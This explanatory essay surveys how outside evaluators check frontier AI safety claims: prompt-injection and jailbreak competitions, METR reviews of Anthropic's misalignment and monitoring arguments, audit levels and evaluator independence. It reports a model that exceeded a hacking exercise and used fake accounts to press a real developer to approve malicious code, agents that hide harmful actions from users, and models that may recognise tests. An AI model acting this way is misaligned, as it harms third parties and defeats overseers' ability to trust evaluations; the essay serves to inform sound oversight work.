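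An attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. An email assistant that forwarded private messages and then told the user would not have counted. The success rates are therefore lower than they would be under the usual definition, but they measure the attacks that victims are least likely to notice. They ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants kept finding new successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end, so a longer competition would probably have found more.

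Comparing those rates is slightly unfair because participants may have used better attacks on some models than on others. So Gray Swan ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. This makes a successful attack on the best-defended model the most dangerous kind to publish. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

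Gray Swan published the scenarios and the grading system, so anyone can build on the test, but outsiders can't repeat the full competition. They get 95 attacks that worked on an open-weight Qwen model and on none of the closed models. Developers get the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Only the British and American government institutes get everything. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring tools, so it benefits from the finding that no model is safe. The institutes' ability to check the data is therefore reassuring, although both helped design the competition, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

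### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

By December 2025, the Institute had jailbroken every model it had tried to test. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025), the results are times, a measure that Davies calls rough:

| Comparison | Time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes for the older, over 7 hours for the newer |
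| The same model, two kinds of request | About 5 hours for biological misuse, 10 minutes for other harmful requests |
| Recent models from different developers | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |

As the second row shows, a developer can truthfully report in a system card that experts needed hours to get dangerous help with biology, even though the same model's safeguards fail within minutes on subjects the developer worked on less. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' deliberate investment. More capable models were only slightly harder to break.

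Government testers still depend on the companies for early access. Anthropic did not let the Institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*.

### METR's review of Anthropic's reasoning

No attack from outside can show whether a company would notice one of its models misbehaving on its internal computers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers don't intend. Three METR researchers examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

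Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the company's mitigations and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models were safe, but their reasons differed, and that difference matters more than the agreement. If good training made the models safe, similar training might make the next ones safe too, but if they were safe because they couldn't do enough damage, the conclusion will no longer hold once Anthropic builds a more capable model. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

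The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore probably trust the monitoring too much, with no way to find this out. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but it could still have said publicly that they pointed towards weaker monitoring.

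The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether its argument was coherent but not whether the underlying records were accurate. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither. The reviewers say they changed only some wording, clarifications and a point of method, and none of their conclusions.

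METR had much deeper access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A customer can't settle that disagreement, but it is specific enough for another reviewer to investigate.

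### Judgments that look like measurements

Some of the choices behind a safety claim can look like technical details. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI cautiously counted this as a success, assuming the model could have done it. A developer that counted refusals as failures could make an equally capable model look less dangerous, and a table of scores would not show why. Martino Lena wants the EU's AI Office to publish a list of the points where developers make such choices, so that they have to explain each one.

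In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection, arguing that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. The objection is strongest for loss of control over AI, which is Cotra's subject. It applies less to the email assistant, whose developer has made a claim with a number, a date and a version.

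### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how thorough a check was. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditors do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company tells them; mostly assess a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for all leading developers |
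| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's assumptions for granted and examine more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review would probably rank near the bottom of this scale, since it relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written. The ranking reflects how much readers must still take on trust and is not a criticism of the reviewers.

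Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. Such an audit might have caught the lapse involving Anthropic's contractors' chats. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, so they have an interest in more auditing. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, which makes them a little easier to trust.

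### Two attempts at a common yardstick

In *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, the research organisation GovAI proposes that developers run shared tests and report the results by type of biological risk, along with false positives and how easily someone can bypass the mitigations. Developers would report separately on each major way they offer the model. A similar rule for prompt injection would have filled the gap in Claude Cowork's results.

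The proposal also recommends stronger mitigations as models become more useful to would-be attackers, a new assessment when someone finds a weakness, and special access for vetted scientists. It acknowledges that current tests mostly cover the model and its nearest defences. Few measure how well a company checks its customers' identities or spots misuse later.

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) present a pipeline that anyone can rerun because its code and data are public. They sorted 1,188 questions from 19 existing benchmarks under the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code must assess. They changed each question in four ways and put it into a simulated working situation, then scored 18 models on the new versions. They left the original questions out of the final scores because models may have seen them in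 training.

Users of the dashboard can switch between a model's average score and its worst score across the five versions of each question. The worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower, but some of that gap would appear even if wording had no effect. If a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time, whatever the wording, its average score is 90. The chance that all five versions of a question get a safe answer is 59%, so its worst-case score is 59. Rewording may well make models less safe, but the gap alone can't prove it.

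The dashboard also shows how much results depend on what a test measures. In the view that Emmerson and colleagues print, SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) scores 71.2 for cyber offence and OpenAI 67.9, with higher scores being safer. Yet FAR.AI broke SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 cheaply in the cyber area and couldn't break OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two projects tested different mixes of models, and the dashboard mostly measures how a model handles harmful requests when no one is trying hard to jailbreak it. A buyer worried about jailbreaks should use FAR.AI's results.

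Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to try the dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it didn't represent.

### How independent are the evaluators?

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of what Sam Altman had pledged in September.

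Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

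METR's published criticism is some evidence against the first point, because a captive reviewer would be unlikely to call the company's report "far from adequate". Friendship can still soften a judgment without anyone noticing, even the reviewer. The point about access is harder to answer, because an evaluator that can lose its access by being too critical has a reason to hold back, even if the company never threatens it. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, but a legal right of access would help more than any of these.

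An evaluator without special access has less to lose by publishing embarrassing results. FAR.AI could publish such results about Grok and Gemini without either company's consent, but it couldn't examine the systems' internals.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's cybersecurity mitigations were turned off, and the model had a real internet connection. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

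Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training improved the models or the models recognised that they were being tested. Either would produce the same test results, but they imply very different behaviour in real use. In its August risk report, Anthropic had already listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

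This problem is probably smaller for jailbreaks. FAR.AI sent its requests through the same APIs that a criminal would use, so a model that refused the testers would most likely refuse the criminal too. The problem is much larger for tests of how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it, because the model may detect that a simulated office is fake. Evaluators could compare how the agent behaves in the simulation and in ordinary work, but they would need the developer's logs.

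### Results that expire

FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, and its result doesn't cover Fable 5.1 or 5.2, which Anthropic has released since. A new version can improve in one area but not in others. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the expert's universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to none, while the number in every other area stayed about the same or rose. METR's October review covered Anthropic's models as of July, so it was already three months behind when it was published.

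Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors attach conditions to every finding and automatically withdraw the finding when any condition no longer holds. They also recommend occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, such as settings. An outside tester of the email assistant could write "valid only for version 2.3 with the September classifier". The developer would have to announce any change, since a customer may have no other way to learn that the classifier is different.
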